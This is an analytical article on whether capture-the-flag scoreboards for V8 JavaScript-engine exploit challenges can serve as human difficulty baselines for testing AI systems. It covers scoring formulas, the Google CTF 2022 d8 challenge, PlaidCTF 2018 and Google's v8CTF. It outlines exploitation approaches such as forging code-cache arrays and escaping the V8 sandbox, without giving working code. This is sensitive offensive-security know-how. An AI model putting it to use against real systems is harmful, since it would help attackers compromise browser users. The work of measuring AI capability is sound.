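# Capture-the-flag solve counts and times as human baselines for V8 exploit difficulty

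## What a V8 challenge asks for and what a scoreboard records

Capture the flag (CTF) competitions are security contests in which teams solve technical challenges and prove each solution by submitting a secret string, the flag. Since at least 2018, some have included challenges on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly (a compact binary format for web programs) in Google's Chrome browser. Contestants must turn a flaw in the engine into a working exploit, a program that makes the engine do what its developers meant to prevent. Scoreboards show how many teams succeeded and sometimes how soon. They are therefore an easily obtained source of evidence on how hard exploit development is for people, which testers of AI systems want to know.

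### The engine

According to V8's README, the engine can run by itself or inside any C++ application. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on V8 bugs, lists Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and Microsoft Edge among the products that ship V8. Attackers care about V8 because any web page can give it code to run. In *The V8 Sandbox* (2024), V8's developers reported that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption (a program overwriting memory it should leave alone) in the process that displays web pages. In 60% of cases, the flaw was in V8.

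V8 compiles JavaScript into machine code while the page is running, and its compilers leave out safety checks that their analysis marks as unnecessary. If the analysis is wrong, the machine code can corrupt memory. Writing the compiler in a memory-safe language doesn't prevent this, although such a language does prevent most memory errors in ordinary programs, such as writing past the end of an array. According to V8's developers, roughly half of the exploited V8 bugs affected one of the compilers. A contestant therefore needs to understand compilers as well as the usual exploitation techniques.

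### What contestants get and what they must deliver

Challenges often target d8, V8's stand-alone command-line program, rather than the whole browser. *V8 Exploitation* (sinamhdv, 2024), a set of nine practice challenges on the teaching site pwn.college, gives players a source patch (a text file of changed lines of code), the build options and the compiled d8. A competition also provides a remote server that holds the flag.

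OmniTmizer, from Pwn2Win CTF 2020, was fairly typical except that it ran on Windows. In *2020 Pwn2Win OmniTmizer Challenge* (2020), a contestant describes getting the patch, the altered d8 and the server's configuration file. The task was to send the server a JavaScript program, apparently of no more than 4,096 bytes, that would escape the limits of JavaScript when run in d8 and read the flag. The contestant's exploit did not work every time, but one success was enough, so a script resubmitted it until the flag came back.

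A challenge can use a planted bug, which the challenge author added to V8 for the competition, or an N-day bug, a real flaw that somebody publicly reported or patched N days ago. With a planted bug, the patch shows where the flaw is, but usually nobody has written about the flaw before. OmniTmizer's patch removed one kind of type check from part of the compiler, and the contestant found that rather straightforward compared with other V8 challenges. An N-day bug may be subtler, since V8's engineers made the mistake by accident and missed it, but contestants may be able to read a bug report, an official fix, or perhaps even an existing exploit.

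A contestant cannot tell from the form of the download which of the two they are facing. For Krautflare, a challenge at 35C3 CTF in December 2018, the organisers put an old, publicly reported V8 bug back into the engine. They linked the report and told players that it contained a rough walkthrough. Even so, 35C3 CTF's archived challenge list shows three solves for Krautflare.

An attacker exploits a bug in stages, first triggering it, then gaining more control over the program's memory, and finally running code of their choice. Lee and Brumley grade 16 separate capabilities along the way. The V8 heap sandbox, a later defence, added a stage by confining the corruption to V8's own region of memory (Groß, 2024, *The V8 Heap Sandbox*). An attacker now needs a second flaw to control the rest of the program's memory.

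Chrome has had the V8 sandbox on by default since about 2022, so challenges from 2018 and 2025 can require quite different amounts of work. The year alone is not a safe guide, because the sandbox is a build option and a challenge author can compile d8 without it. This is one reason to check the build options before comparing two challenges. Groß's *Sandboxing V8* lists another requirement for an attack on the full browser, an escape from Chrome's own sandbox. A challenge that runs d8 by itself does not include that layer.

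### How an online competition runs

35C3 CTF ran online for 48 hours, from 27 to 29 December 2018, and was open to anyone. CTFtime (2018), a site that collects competition results, lists 636 teams. Google CTF has also run for 48 hours, with 675 teams in 2023 (CTFtime, 2023) and 276 in 2025 (CTFtime, 2025). All three contests used the "Jeopardy" format, in which teams choose from a board of separate challenges in categories such as cryptography, web security and "pwn" (exploiting programs), where V8 challenges usually go.

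The number of teams in a CTF is a poor guide to how many tried its V8 challenge. At 35C3 CTF, 612 teams solved a warm-up that hid the flag with only a trivial cipher. At Google CTF 2023, at least 200 of the 675 teams finished on 50 points, while the winner had 7,847. Most of those 200 probably solved one easy challenge and went no further. Nobody knows how many teams seriously attempted Krautflare, so its three solves out of 636 teams don't establish a success rate of half a percent.

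Teams also differ in how much labour they bring, so one line on a scoreboard may represent a lone student or the combined specialists of two established groups. Google lets people play alone or in a team, UMassCTF puts no limit on team size, and the organisers' guide for rCTF, a platform for running competitions, includes "There is no team limit" in its sample rules. The winner at 35C3 CTF played as "KJC+MHackeroni", apparently a merger of two teams.

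Organisers also stagger their releases. 33C3 CTF released a first batch of challenges at the start, announced another for 24 hours later, and added one extra challenge in between. 35C3 CTF published new challenges, and hints for old ones, during the event. Teams have half as long to solve a challenge released halfway through a 48-hour event, and they have already been up for a night when they start it.

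### From final points back to solves

Under fixed scoring, the organisers decide before the event what each challenge is worth, so the points reflect their guess at its difficulty. Under dynamic scoring a challenge loses value as more teams solve it, and every team that has solved it ends up with the same reduced value. The final points are then the solve count in disguise. 35C3 CTF's *FAQ* gives the rule for most of its challenges, which started at 500 points and could fall towards 30. With s for the number of solves (at least one), it is:

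    value = 30 + 470 / (1 + ((s − 1) / 11.92201)^1.206069), rounded

To recover the solve count, turn the formula round:

    s = 1 + 11.92201 × (470 / (value − 30) − 1)^(1 / 1.206069)

CTFtime lists Krautflare at 451 points, for which the second formula gives 3.004 solves. The result is slightly above 3 because the published point value is rounded. The competition's own archive also lists three solves.

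Other competitions use other curves. CTFd is a widely used competition platform, and the standard rule in its *Dynamic Value* documentation subtracts an amount that grows with the square of the solve count, until the value reaches a set minimum. If a challenge starts at 500 points and reaches a minimum of 100 after 20 solves, its value after s solves is 500 − s² until then. Readers can sometimes work out the rule from published scores alone. The team hxp listed points and solves above its write-ups for 38C3 CTF: 833 points for 3 solves, 769 for 4, 714 for 5, 667 for 6, 625 for 7 and 417 for 15. All six pairs fit 10,000 / (s + 9).

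| Solves | 35C3 CTF | CTFd rule (500 to 100, decay 20) | hxp 38C3 CTF (fitted rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 499 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 477 | 496 | 909 |
| 3 | 451 | 491 | 833 |
| 4 | 425 | 484 | 769 |
| 10 | 304 | 400 | 526 |
| 20 | 201 | 100 | 345 |
| 40 | 121 | 100 | 204 |

The method works best for challenges with few solves, as V8 challenges tend to have. It is less precise at higher solve counts. On the 35C3 curve, 102 solves give 63 points and 122 give 57, so several neighbouring counts share each value. Under the CTFd rule in the table, every challenge with 20 or more solves has the same point value. For a very hard challenge, the most important difference is between one solve and none, but the 35C3 rule deducts nothing for the first solve, so a challenge that ended on 500 points could have had either.

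The reader also needs the right parameters. The 35C3 organisers cut the maximum for one challenge from 500 points to 300 during the event because it depended on another challenge. In the current version of rCTF, the public challenge list shows a challenge's current value but not the minimum and maximum needed for the calculation.

### Three measures, two of them on the record

The solve count is the number of teams that submitted a challenge's flag before the competition ended. First solve time, which players call first blood, is the time from a challenge's release to the first correct flag. Working time is the time people spent working on the challenge, rather than the elapsed time.

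Organisers treat the first two as signs of difficulty. In MITRE's *Scoring System*, the rules for its eCTF contest, a flag counts as easier the sooner a team captures it and the more teams do so. But the two signs can give opposite rankings. *Scoring Playground*, from the DEF CON CTF organisers OOO, contains all successful flag submissions from the competition's 2019 to 2021 qualifying rounds. Of the 24 challenges in its 2019 table, LCARS333 was the hardest by solve count, with a single solve, but the third easiest by first solve time, at 23 minutes. The next hardest by solve count, papatrace, had two solves, the first after 751 minutes. The most likely explanation is that LCARS333 was the last part of a series, after LCARS000 and LCARS022, and that the team that solved it had already done most of the work. A release shortly before the end of the round would produce the same numbers.

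The amount of this information that remains public varies. A competition's platform has to log each solve. CTFd stores solves in order and uses the order to break ties, and some formulas in rCTF's *Scoring providers* use the timing of the event as well as solve counts. But the organisers may never publish the log. CTFtime's page for Google CTF 2023 lists only team totals, not the solves or solve times for individual challenges.

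Even the log doesn't record working time. If the first flag for a V8 challenge arrives twelve hours after its release, one person may have worked for all twelve hours, or four people may have, for a total of 48 hours of labour. Someone may also have slept, solved two other challenges, opened this one in the tenth hour and finished it in two. The log entry would be the same in each case. The OmniTmizer contestant came to the challenge after solving one in cryptography, got code running on the server, and then lost more time to a file permission that had nothing to do with V8. A first solve time would include all of this time.

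Failed attempts leave no entry on the scoreboard. The same contestant had worked on V8 challenges at earlier competitions and never finished one in time, and no dataset includes those hours. If every team fails, the record can show at most that a solution would have taken longer than the time available, which statisticians call censoring. EC-Council's *Understanding CTF Scoring Rules* describes a platform that, unusually, does record working time, by adding up all the time a team spends in a challenge, including repeated launches. That total would presumably also include time when the challenge was open but nobody was working on it.

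### Why AI evaluators want a human baseline

Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not public at the time, reached the last stage, running code of its own choice, on 18 of 41 V8 bugs. It had 300 turns for each bug, with each turn consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. The significance of this result depends largely on whether a specialist would need an afternoon or a month for such a bug, and turns can't be converted into human working time. A human baseline, which measures human performance on the same task, would allow that comparison.

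Evaluators can use a baseline in two ways, which need different data. One is to rank challenges by difficulty, for instance to check whether an AI system fails on the same ones people do. Solve counts can rank challenges tolerably well within one competition, where the same teams had the same two days, though factors other than difficulty will affect some of the order. For example, only one team solved a 35C3 CTF challenge that the organisers rated "easy", because players had to solve two others first.

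The other use is to state difficulty in expert hours, as in "a task that takes an experienced exploit developer 20 hours". Such figures can be compared across sets of tasks and understood by people who have never seen a CTF. They also require data on working time, so an evaluator has to recruit professionals and time them, or estimate hours from first solve times by assuming how many people worked on the challenge and when they started.

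Either way, a human baseline requires that people solved the challenges. The security firm OtterSec writes in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that AI now solves most Jeopardy challenges in one attempt and that their leaderboards increasingly measure spending on AI. Older scoreboards are less affected by AI, but the oldest date from before the V8 sandbox, when a challenge could require a shorter exploit than an AI system has to build against V8 today.

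## Google CTF 2022: one V8 challenge from release to solves

Google CTF 2022 included a V8 challenge named d8. Its author, its second solver and a team that found an unintended solution (one the author did not foresee) all published accounts of it. Together they give some of the detail that a scoreboard leaves out, which is unusual for a CTF challenge. The solve count for d8 no longer seems to be public.

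### What d8 asked for

V8 can save a compiled script as a code cache and reuse it the next time the script runs. In the d8 challenge, players uploaded a code cache they had made and tried to get the program that loaded it to run code of their choice. That program was a small loader supplied with the challenge, not V8's command-line program, which is also called d8. pzread (2022) writes in *Google CTF 2022 Pwn d8 Author's Write-up* that the idea came from studying how V8 reads these caches. V8 rebuilds objects from the file without checking that their sizes make sense or that they are valid objects.

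V8's source code warns developers that cached data must come from a trusted source, but the loader accepted a cache from anybody. This is not a bug in the usual sense. The patch added no flaw to the engine itself, and the V8 version, which was about six weeks old, had no N-day bug. Contestants had to work this out themselves. The team with the unintended solution first considered whether d8 was an N-day challenge, but decided it was not because none of the exploitable bugs reported since that release were public yet.

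The intended solution was to forge an array in the cache with a stated length greater than its actual memory. JavaScript stored in the same cache could then read and write past the end of the array, and the steps from there to running code are fairly well known. pzread, who invented the challenge, was stuck "for a while" on a different object that looks like the obvious one to forge but only lets the attacker read memory.

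pzread also switched off a protection for the memory that holds compiled WebAssembly, which V8 had recently begun to enable by default. The challenge was probably solvable with the protection on, in pzread's view, but there wasn't enough time to test that. Players therefore faced a somewhat weaker engine than the version number would suggest, for a reason that had more to do with the author's schedule than with any plan for how hard d8 should be.

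### What is left of the scoreboard

Google (2022) announced that the contest would run from 18:00 UTC on 1 July to 18:00 UTC on 3 July. CTFtime lists d8 among the challenges but leaves its points blank. No timestamps seem to survive for d8's release or any of its solves.

The second solver calls his solve "second blood" in his write-up, so at least two teams solved the challenge. The team with the unintended solution may have solved it first or may have come later.

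The final points would have been enough to recover the count. Three web challenges from the same weekend have both figures on record: 105 solves and 119 points for LOG4J, 43 and 218 for LOG4J2, and 10 and 363 for HORKOS. With s for the number of solves, all three fit this rule:

    value = 500 − 80 × log2((s + 3) / 4), rounded down

Three pairs are not many for fitting a curve, but there is a further check. At low solve counts the rule skips most point values. Between 308 and 320, for example, it allows only 314, which is what CTFtime shows for the hardware challenge ILIKETRAINS. The other values on CTFtime's list are also ones that the rule can produce, apart from two challenges at 50 points, which was apparently the minimum. Turned round, the rule gives solve counts for challenges that have only their points on record:

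| Challenge | Kind | Final points | Solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOG4J | web | 119 | 105 (reported) |
| segfault labyrinth | pwn | 189 | 56 (from points) |
| OCR | machine learning | 208 | 47 (from points) |
| LOG4J2 | web | 218 | 43 (reported) |
| FixedASLR | pwn | 240 | 35 (from points) |
| ILIKETRAINS | hardware | 314 | 17 (from points) |
| HORKOS | web | 363 | 10 (reported) |
| d8 | pwn (V8) | at most 474 | at least 2 |

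The bound for d8 comes from its two known solves. The challenge would have been worth 453 points after three solves and 420 after five, so an old screenshot of the challenge board would show how many teams solved it.

A V8 challenge from openECSC, a 2024 competition, is much better documented. *Exploiting V8 at openECSC* (2024) reproduces the challenge's entry, which lists 6 solves, 418 points and a first solve at 18:02:34 UTC on 15 May. A reader still needs the release time to calculate how long the first solve took.

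### The second solver's weekend

One player's account gives a rough idea of how long d8 took to solve. In *Google CTF 2022 d8* (2022), a member of the team r3kapig writes that he spent the first day on OCR, a challenge about training a small neural network to read handwriting, without solving it. He spent all of the second day on d8, which was closer to what he knew, and solved it at midnight.

He spent much of that day on ideas that didn't work. The functions that V8's documentation named for creating a code cache did not exist in this version, so he had to find the right one in the source. He hoped to overwrite machine code in the cache, but it doesn't contain any. It does store V8's bytecode, the intermediate instructions that the engine produces from JavaScript, so he turned to that. One way of abusing the bytecode looked promising, but a friend told him that V8's developers had already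 blocked it, so he spent little time on it. Another reached out-of-bounds memory, but he had little control over the contents there. A third idea worked, but only after his first attempt to put his own data within reach had failed.

He calls the rest of the exploit "very regular" and leaves it out of the write-up. Someone new to V8 would have had to learn that part during the contest, which might have taken another day. They probably would not have solved the challenge, but if they had, their solve would have looked the same on the scoreboard.

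The account doesn't give a time zone, so "midnight" could be any of several points in the contest. Most places had two midnights in those 48 hours, and he presumably means the second, since a day on OCR and a day on d8 came before it. Suppose that d8 was available from the start and that he began work on it at ten in the morning, which would make his working time 14 hours at most. The scoreboard would then have shown one of these times:

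| If he was in | Contest opened (local time) | Start on d8, hours after opening | Solve, hours after opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Europe | Friday 20:00 | 14 | 28 |
| Eastern US | Friday 14:00 | 20 | 34 |
| Western US | Friday 11:00 | 23 | 37 |
| China | Saturday 02:00 | 32 | 46 |

The time on the scoreboard is 2 to 3.3 times the solver's working time, depending on where he lived. The entire difference comes from his late start, because he was asleep or busy with OCR before then. If Google released d8 some hours into the contest, the gap would be smaller.

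However, the 14 hours cover only his own time, so the total labour behind r3kapig's flag was probably somewhat greater. He writes "we" for much of the work, and his friend's advice spared him at least one dead end.

If the times in the table are Chinese time, the last row shows that r3kapig got the flag two hours before the contest closed. A few more hours on OCR, or one more bad idea on d8, would have left the team without a solve and lowered the solve count by one.

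### Two routes to one flag

The r3kapig player altered bytecode, while pzread forged a whole array. Both made V8 access memory it shouldn't, then had to turn that error into control of the program. Another team got the flag without corrupting memory.

That team also hoped at first to find machine code in the cache. When there was none, the team spent a few hours changing its own copy of V8 to save some, but the engine would not load the result. Team members later noticed that a cache could call helper functions inside V8 that ordinary scripts can't reach. One of these, used mainly for testing, loads WebAssembly already compiled to machine code and does not check that code. The team could therefore supply its own machine code and have V8 run it.

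Everyone who solved d8 had to work out what a code cache is and how to get a forged one past the loader's basic checks. After that, the two routes had little in common. The memory route requires the skills people usually associate with V8 exploitation, such as predicting where objects will lie in memory and building up from a small error to full control. The other route requires patiently searching V8's source for a function that already does what the attacker wants. A solver who took this second route would reach the top of the 16-capability scale in Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench without most of the steps in between.

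The unintended route was probably easier for someone who read code well but had never exploited V8, because it has far fewer steps that can go wrong. It might not have saved the r3kapig player much time, since he found the last part of the memory route routine. Nobody published working times for both routes, and the team that took the shorter one still lost hours before finding it.

The solve count includes both intended and unintended solutions, so it gives only an upper limit on how many teams could do the intended task. The number of intended solutions gives a lower limit. If d8 had ended with six solves, four of them unintended, the answer would be between two and six, because some of those four teams might have managed the intended task without the shortcut. Finding the lower limit requires knowing how each team solved the challenge, and most teams never publish a write-up.

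If an evaluator gives d8 to an AI system and the system finds the shortcut, it has solved the challenge as fairly as the human team did, but its success would be little evidence of whether it can exploit memory corruption in V8.

### How teams spend 48 hours

Teams have to choose a challenge before they know how hard it is. Under a scoring rule like this one, every challenge starts at about the same value, so the points would have been little help on Friday evening. They become a better guide to difficulty as teams submit flags. By the end, OCR had fallen to 208 points, while d8 was still worth 474 to the second team that solved it. The change in point values may be part of why the r3kapig player switched challenges, although the only reason he gives is that he knew V8 better.

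A team with nobody who knew V8 would have done better to try FixedASLR and OCR than d8. Dozens of teams solved each of those two challenges, which together finished at 448 points, nearly as much as d8 after two solves. The incentive to try d8 also depended on a team's place in the ranking. Google offered more than $40,000 in prizes and places for the top eight teams in Hackceler8, its follow-up contest in speedrunning and hacking. A team in tenth place late on Sunday could have good reason to work through the night on a challenge worth over 400 points, while a team in two-hundredth place had little reason besides curiosity to open it.

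Specialists matter even more. OCR had about 47 solves, so it looks far easier than challenges with single-figure counts, but a player good enough for d8, on one of the first two teams to solve it, spent a day failing at OCR. Even within browser security, the specialities are narrow. *Exploiting V8 at openECSC* is by a player who had already found seven Chrome security flaws that received CVE numbers, but had never before taken a V8 memory corruption bug all the way to running code.

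Players also skip challenges that their teammates are handling. In *GoogleCTF 2022 Notes* (2022), a player who worked on the web challenges says he didn't look into LOG4J much because his teammates solved it quickly. He solved HORKOS himself after a long struggle and almost solved POSTVIEWER, where he had the right idea but couldn't get two events to happen in the right order. HORKOS and POSTVIEWER both finished with ten solves, and POSTVIEWER's count doesn't include his near miss. *Google CTF 2022 WriteUps* (2022), by a player who says he solved only some of the easier challenges, marks with an asterisk every challenge he tried during the contest but finished only afterwards. If every player had marked challenges this way, their write-ups would provide something close to a count of attempts.

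Time zones have a limited effect on these results. Any 48 hours contain two days and two nights everywhere, so players have the same number of waking hours, but those hours fall at different points in the contest. A player in China who was asleep when the contest opened at two on Saturday morning and got up at nine would have read the first challenge at least seven hours after the opening. In California, the contest opened at eleven on Friday morning, when a player was possibly at work. Large teams with members on several continents can avoid most of the delay, which is one more reason that their first solve times are shorter.

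A low solve count can come from many failures or from few attempts. In an invented example, 10 of 40 teams solve a web challenge and 2 of 4 teams solve a V8 challenge. The V8 challenge looks five times as hard by solve count, even though only half the teams that tried it failed, compared with three quarters for the web challenge. Nobody knows the real figures for d8.

### Do strong teams try everything?

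People who rely on solve counts can reasonably reply that strong teams want the points and have enough members to cover the whole board, so somebody competent will eventually look at every valuable challenge. On this view, a V8 challenge that ends with two or three solves was hard for good players, regardless of what the other several hundred teams were doing.

In some contests, the winners evidently did try everything. *BlockCTF 2024 100% Speedrun WR (7:38:22)* (ctf.gg, 2024) is a winning team's account of solving every challenge in a 24-hour event in 7 hours and 38 minutes. But the team describes BlockCTF as a quick midweek event. Google's contests have been harder to complete. In 2017, no team solved every challenge, although at least two teams solved each one (Google CTF, 2017). The totals don't show whether the best teams tried everything and failed at some of it or ran out of people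 and time.

d8 supports the defence up to a point. r3kapig had somebody who knew V8, and he did get to the challenge in the end, even after a bad first day. In that sense the scoreboard caught a capable team's attempt. But the attempt depended on one person, who was unavailable for the first half of the contest because he was working on something else. A team can try everything and still give its hardest challenge only the hours that its one specialist has left. This does more damage to first solve times than to solve counts, because a late start always lengthens the time but removes the solve only if the contest ends first.

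A weaker form of the defence is that even a skipped challenge gives some evidence of difficulty, because experienced players skip what they expect to fail at. Players who skip a challenge when they see "V8" are often right about its difficulty, but some may have been wrong about d8. They would have expected an ordinary V8 exploit from the name, but one of the ways to the flag needed none of the memory corruption skills they might have worried about lacking.

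How well the defence holds for d8 depends on how many of the top 20 or so teams had a V8 specialist work on it, and for how long. Google's servers presumably recorded which addresses sent code caches to the challenge, including failed ones. Those records would have given at least a rough list of the teams that got far enough to test something, but Google doesn't seem to have published one.

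## Challenges with a public patch: PlaidCTF 2018 and Google's v8CTF

PlaidCTF 2018 included a V8 challenge, "roll a d8", whose description linked to a real bug report in the tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google's v8CTF, which started in 2023, pays people to exploit V8 bugs even when the developers have already fixed them. In both cases, someone else had already done part of the exploit developer's work in public, so solve data can measure only the rest. By contrast, players who attempted d8 at Google CTF 2022 had no published bug to look up.

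### "roll a d8"

PlaidCTF 2018 took place over the first weekend of May. *dc ctf 2018 quals*, a page by the DEF CON organisers, Order of the Overflow, lists it among the contests whose winners went straight to the DEF CON finals, so strong teams had good reason to enter. The field was also large, as CTFtime shows one team in 642nd place with a single point.

The CTFtime description of "roll a d8" ends with the link and a joke that it "might only be helpful to Google employees... or is it?" The joke makes most sense if the bug report was still closed to the public, as reports of V8 security bugs often are for some time after the fix. But the link contained the bug's number, and V8's developers put bug numbers in their commit messages, so anyone could search V8's public commit history for that number.

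That search led to the fix and to a regression test, a short script that developers keep to catch a bug if it comes back. The team irGeeks writes on CTFtime that it found the test thanks to the link. In *Exploit for the "roll a d8" challenge of PlaidCTF 2018*, Groß (2018) labels his solution an N-day exploit and names the change that fixed the bug. Contestants therefore had the corrected code and a script that triggered the flaw, even if they couldn't read the report. irGeeks doesn't mention any existing exploit to copy.

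The solve count and solve times for "roll a d8" don't seem to be online, and they can't be inferred from its point value. The challenge was worth 350 points, and CTFtime lists similarly round values for the others, such as 150 and 800, which suggests that points were fixed in advance rather than adjusted by the number of solves. CTFtime has one write-up for "roll a d8" and seven for macsh, a 125-point cryptography challenge. This is consistent with a low solve count but is only weak evidence for one.

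The 350 points are at least the organisers' own estimate of difficulty, which they made knowing that players would have the link. A year earlier, according to CTFtime, they had assigned 600 points to Chakrazy, the JavaScript engine challenge that the description mentions as a predecessor. The lower value may reflect the public fix, an easier bug, or another year of practice among the players, and two point values aren't enough to separate these explanations.

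### What each public item removes

Someone who starts with only the engine's source code has to find a flaw, understand it, write a script that triggers it, turn the trigger into control over memory and get from there to running code. Each thing that becomes public takes some of this away:

| Public item | Work it removes | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bug number | Searching the engine for a flaw | Finding the fix, then everything below |
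| Fix | Locating the flaw and much of the work of understanding it | Writing a script that triggers it |
| Regression test | Writing that script | Turning the trigger into control over memory |
| Detailed analysis | Understanding the cause, and sometimes the first stages of the exploit | Adapting it to this build and finishing the exploit |
| Working exploit | Nearly everything | Adjusting it to the version and the server |

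For "roll a d8", the test was probably the most useful item. irGeeks studied it and worked out that the bug could make two arrays share the same memory, which the team calls "an amazing property". The team's write-up lists only four more steps to the flag, all of which V8 specialists of the time would have recognised. Teams that didn't think to search V8's history had more work to do. If the solve count is ever found, it will partly reflect how many players knew how V8's developers label their changes.

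The remaining work can still be hard. Krautflare's players had a bug report with a rough walkthrough, and only three teams solved it.

A planted bug can also have a public explanation. The patch for *ezv8 revenge*, another V8 challenge, undoes the fix for a flaw from 2020. The write-up, also titled *ezv8 revenge*, describes searching for a term from the patch and finding a detailed analysis of the original flaw. Listing the challenge as "planted bug, no public information" would therefore be wrong, even though the organisers added the bug themselves.

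Even a new bug may resemble a well-documented one. Zellic's *Fuzzing to Zero-Day* describes a V8 compiler flaw that the security firm's researchers exploited in 2025. They point out that in the flaw from 2020, the compiler also failed to account for an operation's side effects, though the operation was different, so anyone who had solved ezv8 revenge would have seen the pattern before.

### How v8CTF works

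Google launched v8CTF on 6 October 2023. According to Google's *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023), the company wanted to learn how outside researchers exploit V8 and to test new defences against real exploits. It had been paying for exploits of known Linux kernel bugs since 2020. In v8CTF, researchers have to exploit a copy of V8 running on Google's servers, retrieve the flag and submit it through a form. The programme has no closing date.

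A valid submission earns $10,000. Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM* reports that the exploit must take less than five minutes on average and succeed at least 80% of the time. Ordinary CTFs usually accept less reliable exploits. The OmniTmizer contestant, for example, got the flag by resubmitting an unreliable exploit until it worked. An exploit that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, so it would probably earn the points in an ordinary CTF, but v8CTF would reject it. Making an exploit reliable can take a good deal of extra work, which CTF solve times often don't include.

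The rules also limit who has a reason to try. According to Lee and Brumley, Google pays the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a bug against the version Google is running. Anyone who later exploits the same bug apparently gets nothing.

v8CTF's definition of a 0-day (a previously unknown bug) is unusual. SecurityWeek quotes the rule, under which a submission counts as a 0-day if the same person reported the bug, going by the email address. Everything else is an N-day. The category therefore depends on who found the bug and not on what was public when the exploit arrived. As the rule is worded, researchers could report a bug, wait for the fix to appear, exploit the older version still running on Google's server and have the result count as a 0-day. They would also have known the bug for longer than anyone else. An evaluator who wants exploits written without a public fix can't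 get them by filtering for the 0-day label.

The reward was still $10,000 in May 2026, according to Lee and Brumley, whose ExploitBench consists of 41 bugs eligible for it. Google changed its main Chrome rewards that year, and SecurityWeek reported that payments for individual bugs might fall as a result. The task has changed much more than the reward, because Google updates the V8 version on its server and V8's developers keep blocking techniques that earlier exploits relied on.

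### The first accepted exploit

The researcher madStacks took the first v8CTF flag, and an account survives in a repost, CTFIOT's *Start Your Engines*. madStacks enjoyed writing V8 exploits but couldn't start until a couple of weeks after the launch, and was surprised that nobody had submitted anything. The exploit then took "a caffeine-fueled 48 hours of trial and error".

madStacks began by searching V8's change history for a bug that looked easy to exploit. One fix stood out because its regression test both triggered the flaw and visibly corrupted an object in memory. The bug report was still closed, as madStacks, in *v8CTF submission 45ff096edfe1*, told Google, so the position was much like that of the PlaidCTF players who had followed the link. To save time, madStacks started building on the test straight away and left most of the analysis of the bug for later.

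Escaping the V8 sandbox was the hard part. CTFIOT's text calls the earlier stage, gaining control over memory inside the sandbox, "very straightforward". madStacks had three recent write-ups to learn from, including the author's solution to a Google CTF 2023 challenge, but V8 had since changed and none of their techniques fully worked. One idea failed after a long search through memory. madStacks eventually combined parts of two others, and had to redo some of the work when moving the exploit from d8 to Chrome. An easier way to do one step turned up too late to be useful.

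The 48 hours are therefore a rough figure for one experienced person who started with a fix, a test and several partly outdated write-ups. They are probably total elapsed time, including sleep. Six hours of sleep on each of two nights would leave 36 hours, though the caffeine suggests the person slept less.

A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, made the second valid submission, again using a bug that someone else had reported. Its talk, *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* (2024), describes a flaw that makes V8 confuse a four-byte number with an object. According to the team, the bug may have been infeasible to exploit before V8 began compressing pointers. The bug's difficulty depends on the V8 version as well as the information available, so a label that names only the bug is incomplete.

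Zellic's researchers, whose 0-day submission Google confirmed on 6 March 2025, had plenty of practice. Before analysing their bug, they swapped one function call for another on a hunch and immediately had the first building block of an exploit. They said V8 exploitation of this sort "feels like muscle memory". Another researcher with the same bug and test script might have needed much longer to think of the swap.

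### Contest hours and days since a patch

"roll a d8" and the first v8CTF submission started from similar public information, but they differ in most other ways:

| | "roll a d8" | First v8CTF exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the bug | The organisers | The solver |
| Public fix and regression test | Yes | Yes |
| V8 sandbox | Did not exist yet | Present, though incomplete |
| Deadline | End of the contest | None, but a rival could submit first |
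| Required reliability | Probably one success | At least 80% |
| Reward | 350 points | $10,000 |

The first solve time for "roll a d8" couldn't be longer than the contest. For v8CTF, the nearest equivalent is the number of days from the publication of a fix to the first accepted exploit. That interval has no fixed upper limit, and perhaps nobody is working on the bug for much of it. madStacks doesn't give the date of the fix. Even counting only from the launch of v8CTF, the flag took about 16 days, eight times the 48 hours that the exploit took. By comparison, the time on the contest clock for the second solver of d8 at Google CTF 2022 was 2 to 3.3 times the working time.

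The two weeks without a submission, despite the $10,000 reward, are not good evidence that the task was very hard. It was certainly not easy, since the standard way out of the sandbox had just stopped working. But the programme was new, few people in the world could attempt the task, and madStacks, who could and wanted to, was not free to start.

The interval from fix to flag can also be too short, because people can prepare. The sandbox escape, which is much of what makes a modern V8 exploit difficult, doesn't depend on which bug the attacker starts with. A specialist could spend weeks on an escape, wait for a suitable fix to appear, and add the bug-specific part in an afternoon. The interval would then include only the afternoon. A CTF player can also bring old code, but it may not suit the challenge the organisers have chosen.

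The solver's freedom to choose matters at least as much. Every PlaidCTF team faced the same V8 bug, whereas a v8CTF researcher can read through recent fixes and pick the one that looks easiest, as madStacks did. The recorded time is therefore for the most promising bug that a capable person noticed, and it will usually be shorter than the time for a typical bug. Bugs that nobody exploits can't be ranked as harder, because a researcher needs only one exploitable bug to get the flag and an untouched bug may have been somebody's second choice.

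v8CTF's record is better suited to a more modest use. An accepted exploit proves that at least one person could exploit that bug in that version, reliably and with the defences of the day in place. The scoreboard of a contest that ended with no solves can't establish even that the task was possible.

### Giving people and AI systems the same information

How much a public fix or test shortens the work depends on what is left to do afterwards. Suppose that a specialist needs 60 hours to find a certain bug, 8 to write a script that triggers it and 4 to gain control over some memory. From there, running code takes another 4 hours if V8 has no sandbox and 28 if it has one. These numbers are invented, but the order of the last two fits madStacks's experience. The total working time would be:

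| What the specialist gets | Without the V8 sandbox | With the V8 sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Source code only | 76 hours | 100 hours |
| The fix | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| The fix and a regression test | 8 hours | 32 hours |

In this example, exploiting the same bug can take 8 hours or 100, depending on whether there is a sandbox and whether solvers have the fix and its regression test. Adding the test halves the work without a sandbox but saves only a fifth of it with one. The test arguably matters less than it did in 2018, since the sandbox is now the main obstacle. This is less true of the fix, which still saves 60 of the 100 hours.

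A difficulty label therefore needs to state the conditions the solver worked under, because "V8 exploit, 48 hours" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to compare the task with another. For "roll a d8", the label might read "N-day bug, fix and regression test public, report probably closed, no V8 sandbox". For madStacks's exploit, it would add the incomplete sandbox, the 80% reliability rule and the solver's choice of bug.

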